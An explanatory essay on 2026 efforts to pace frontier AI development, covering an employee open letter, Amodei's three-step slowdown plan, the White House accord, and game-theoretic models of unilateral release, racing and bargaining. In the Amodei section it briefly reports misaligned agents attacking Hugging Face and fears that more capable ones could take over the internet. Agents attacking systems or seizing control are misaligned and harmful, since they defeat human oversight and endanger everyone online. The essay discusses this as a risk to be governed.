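In late July, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A week later it had more than 1,300.

The open letter's signatories wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they wanted the option to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now. People with different risk thresholds could therefore sign the same text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also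 notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

The employees could warn, refuse work or resign, but their signatures on the petition did not bind anyone. Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, backed the petition in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and also called for mandatory rules.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

In September Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second is his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thinks even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

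His plan has three steps, and each needs the consent of more people than the one before:

- A company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that everyone complies.

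Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. President Trump refused. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and quotes China's state-run Global Times as calling the plan an attempt to curb Chinese development.

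The first step, the only one that could succeed without these people, has succeeded. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

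Amodei says developers' choices change the risk of an AI disaster, so he rejects comparing AI development to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A group therefore has good reason to estimate the risk separately for each policy, but it still has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Amodei believes the right choices can make that risk very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and finds even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

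### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised internal controls on its most advanced models, a team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. Zuckerberg called this arrangement "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

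The accord creates no legal duty, and Trump said that companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so each company chooses who checks its work. The auditor reports to the company's own board committee. A bad report could embarrass a company, but the accord gives the auditor no power to stop a release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts the accord with an order Trump issued in June, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of models before release. It also notes that a new federal task force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October.

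On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and that they will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. These milestones may make accidents less likely, but they do not set a level of risk that everyone has agreed to accept. The public, other countries and developers outside the six companies had no vote, even though polls had found majority support for mandatory standards.

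### When anyone can act and when everyone must agree

How many parties must consent to a release can matter more than how cautious they are on average. Suppose five developers could each build the same system. They agree that it would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if released today, and that safety work cuts this risk by 10 percent a year. The highest risks they would accept are 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent.

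| Developers who must approve | Launch date | Catastrophe probability at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 8.7 years from now | 20% |
| Any two | 15.3 years from now | 10% |
| Any three | 21.9 years from now | 5% |
| Any four | 30.6 years from now | 2% |
| All five | 37.1 years from now | 1% |

The least cautious developer sets the risk for everyone if any developer can launch alone, while the most cautious sets the delay if all must agree. Each new party can make the risk or the delay more extreme. Adding a sixth developer with a threshold of 40 percent would bring a unilateral launch forward to 2.1 years from now, while adding one with a threshold of 0.1 percent would push a unanimous launch back to 59 years from now.

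Competition can also make developers act less cautiously than they would like. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both refuse. The table gives one company's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choice.

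| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each side scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 each instead of the 3 they would get if neither raced. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make not racing the better choice. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 2.

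If the company instead fears the catastrophe enough that racing alone is worth only 2.5, it prefers to slow down if its rival does, and to race only if its rival races. Evaluators who can assure each side that the other has slowed down may then be enough, without any penalty. Whether Amodei's first step can work without the second therefore depends partly on how much of the danger each company expects to bear itself.

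### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers with the same risk threshold may take too much risk if each acts on its own estimate of the danger. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The more developers who can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one badly underestimates the danger.

Suppose five developers would all release a system if its risk were below 5 percent. Their estimates of the risk are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. About two-thirds of the estimates fall between half and double the true risk. The table compares a system they should hold back with one they should release.

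| Rule | Chance of release if the true risk is 10% | Chance of release if the true risk is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A single developer decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of the five can release | 58% | More than 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |
| All use the geometric mean of their estimates | 1% | 99% |

When any developer can release a system on its own, the group will probably release the dangerous one, even though each developer would usually decide correctly. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates this mistake but blocks the safer system more than half the time. A majority vote or a pooled estimate does well in both cases.

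Developers who cannot agree on a common rule can still correct for the curse on their own. A developer that is alone in wanting to release should suspect that its risk estimate is too low. In this example, each of the five would have to release only if its estimate was below about 2.8 percent, instead of 5 percent, to bring the chance of releasing the 10 percent system back down to 16 percent.

These numbers hold only if the developers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would make the same mistake, and the dangerous system would be released 16 percent of the time under every rule in the table. Evaluators who work with several companies can spread good information quickly, but they can also spread errors.

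### Bargaining over a delay

Two parties who disagree about timing can also negotiate. Nash's method picks the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. He derived it from four requirements. No other option should be better for both sides, and two sides in identical positions should get the same. The result should not change if one side's utility is measured on a different scale, or if an option the parties would not have chosen is removed.

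Suppose a company and a government are negotiating over a delay of d years. Measured in billions of dollars, a release is worth 10 − d to the company and 4d − d²/4 to the government, which values the first years of safety work most. The company's favourite delay is zero and the government's is eight years. If neither gets anything without a deal, Nash's method maximises

(10 − d) × (4d − d²/4)

The product is highest at a delay of four years, which is worth 6 to the company and 12 to the government.

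The parties could also make side payments. They would then choose a six-year delay, which has the highest total value, and use a payment to split the gain from their deal equally. The next table shows how the result depends on what each side can get alone.

| Value without a deal (company, government) | Delay without payments | Delay with payments | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4.0 years | 6 years | Government pays 5.5 |
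| 7, 0 | 1.4 years | 6 years | Government pays 9 |
| 10, 0 | None | 6 years | Government pays 10.5 |
| 0, 13 | 6.6 years | 6 years | Company pays 1 |

In the third row, the company can release immediately without a deal, so it has no reason to accept any delay unless somebody compensates it. In the last row, the government can block the release and has a good alternative to a deal, so the company compensates the government for a slightly earlier date. The company could offer money or a share of the benefits, such as a promise of cheap access to medicines that the system makes possible.

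Payments can make a longer delay acceptable to both sides, but they also reward the ability to cause harm. The company receives the most when it could release the system on its own, which might encourage others to acquire the same ability. Compensation must also come before the release, because people who die in a catastrophe cannot benefit from a later payment. The two parties may also agree on a date that suits them both but harms people who have no part in the negotiation.

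The fallback also matters between countries. In his November essay, Amodei wants the United States to pursue safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. If these controls slow Chinese AI, they weaken China's fallback, and the bargaining model would predict terms closer to what the United States wants. The Global Times' reaction shows the drawback of this approach, since a country that sees a safety proposal as a way to hold it back may refuse to negotiate.

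### Agreeing before the winners are known

It can be easier to reach an agreement when nobody knows who will gain from it. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, studies two factions, A and B, that must both approve a project. It costs each of them c and brings a benefit of 1 to only one. If p is the probability that A is the winner, their expected gains are

A: p − c

B: 1 − p − c

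Both factions can support the project only while p lies between c and 1 − c. If they put off the vote, news may reveal the winner, and the loser will then block the project forever.

Suppose two countries are considering a joint AI project with a downside of 0.3 for each, including its share of the danger. Country A has a 60 percent chance of being the winner. If it is, the news will take an average of two years to arrive. If Country B is the winner, no news will arrive before they act. Neither country discounts the future.

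Approving the project now would give A an expected gain of 0.3 and B 0.1. But each year without news makes it more likely that B is the winner, so B prefers to wait. B votes yes after about 2.5 years, when A's chance of being the winner has fallen to 30 percent and A is about to withdraw its support. There is a 43 percent chance that news ends the project before then. Waiting raises B's expected gain to 0.23 but reduces A's to zero, so the total drops from 0.40 to 0.23.

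A deadline would help, because both countries would approve the project if they had to vote immediately or abandon it. Ginzburg finds that a deadline is often best for the group as a whole, and that a compulsory waiting period never makes the group better off.

A worse project can also be more likely to pass. If the cost rises to 0.4 for each country, A will withdraw its support sooner, so B votes yes after only 1.6 years. The chance of approval rises from 57 to 67 percent. Lowering A's initial chance of winning has a similar effect. At the original cost, a fall from 60 to 50 percent raises the chance of approval to 71 percent, makes B better off and leaves A no worse off. (Ginzburg's printed proposition gives the opposite direction for payoffs, but his abstract and proof support this one.)

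An agreement to slow AI development could work in the same way if every country gives something up but the agreement mainly protects whichever country would have lost the race. Countries should then find it easiest to agree before they know who is ahead. By September 2026, Alberto thought two American companies dominated the field and China was far behind. Trump's reply also suggests that he expected to gain from a race, although he may have had other reasons to refuse.

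Ginzburg's argument for deadlines does not apply to every decision about AI. In his model, waiting reveals who will benefit from a project but never improves the project. But delaying the release of a dangerous AI system can make it safer, which may be worth the risk that the agreement collapses. So a deadline suits agreeing on the rules of a slowdown better than ending one.

### The case for central coordination and the case against

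A central authority could set one limit for every developer, so the least cautious would no longer determine how much risk everyone faces. It could also protect companies that want to be careful. Growiec and Prettner point out that a firm may have to give up human control over its decisions if competitors without that constraint become more efficient. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei making a similar case for regulation, because a law would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

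The American Conservative argues that the result would be a cartel. Large companies can afford evaluators and compliance staff, while new ones may not survive the expense. Limits on progress could also preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when they take effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it down. But Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, so he mainly objects to letting the industry police itself.

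A government authority could still be wrong, even without the same commercial interest. In the example of the five developers, a single decision-maker approves the dangerous system 16 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a majority of independent judges. An authority that relied on one official estimate would lose the protection of several independent judgments. It could also postpone a useful system indefinitely, use its control over AI for political ends, or give in to the companies it regulates. If it covered only one country, developers elsewhere could still go ahead.

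Central control is easiest to justify for the few systems that could harm everyone if a single developer made a mistake. Applying the rules only to those systems would partly answer the cartel objection, because most new companies would not have to comply. The authority could also get separate estimates from several independent evaluators, chosen by neither the developer nor its rivals. But as dangerous capabilities became cheaper to build, the rules would have to cover more small companies, and would again burden newcomers.
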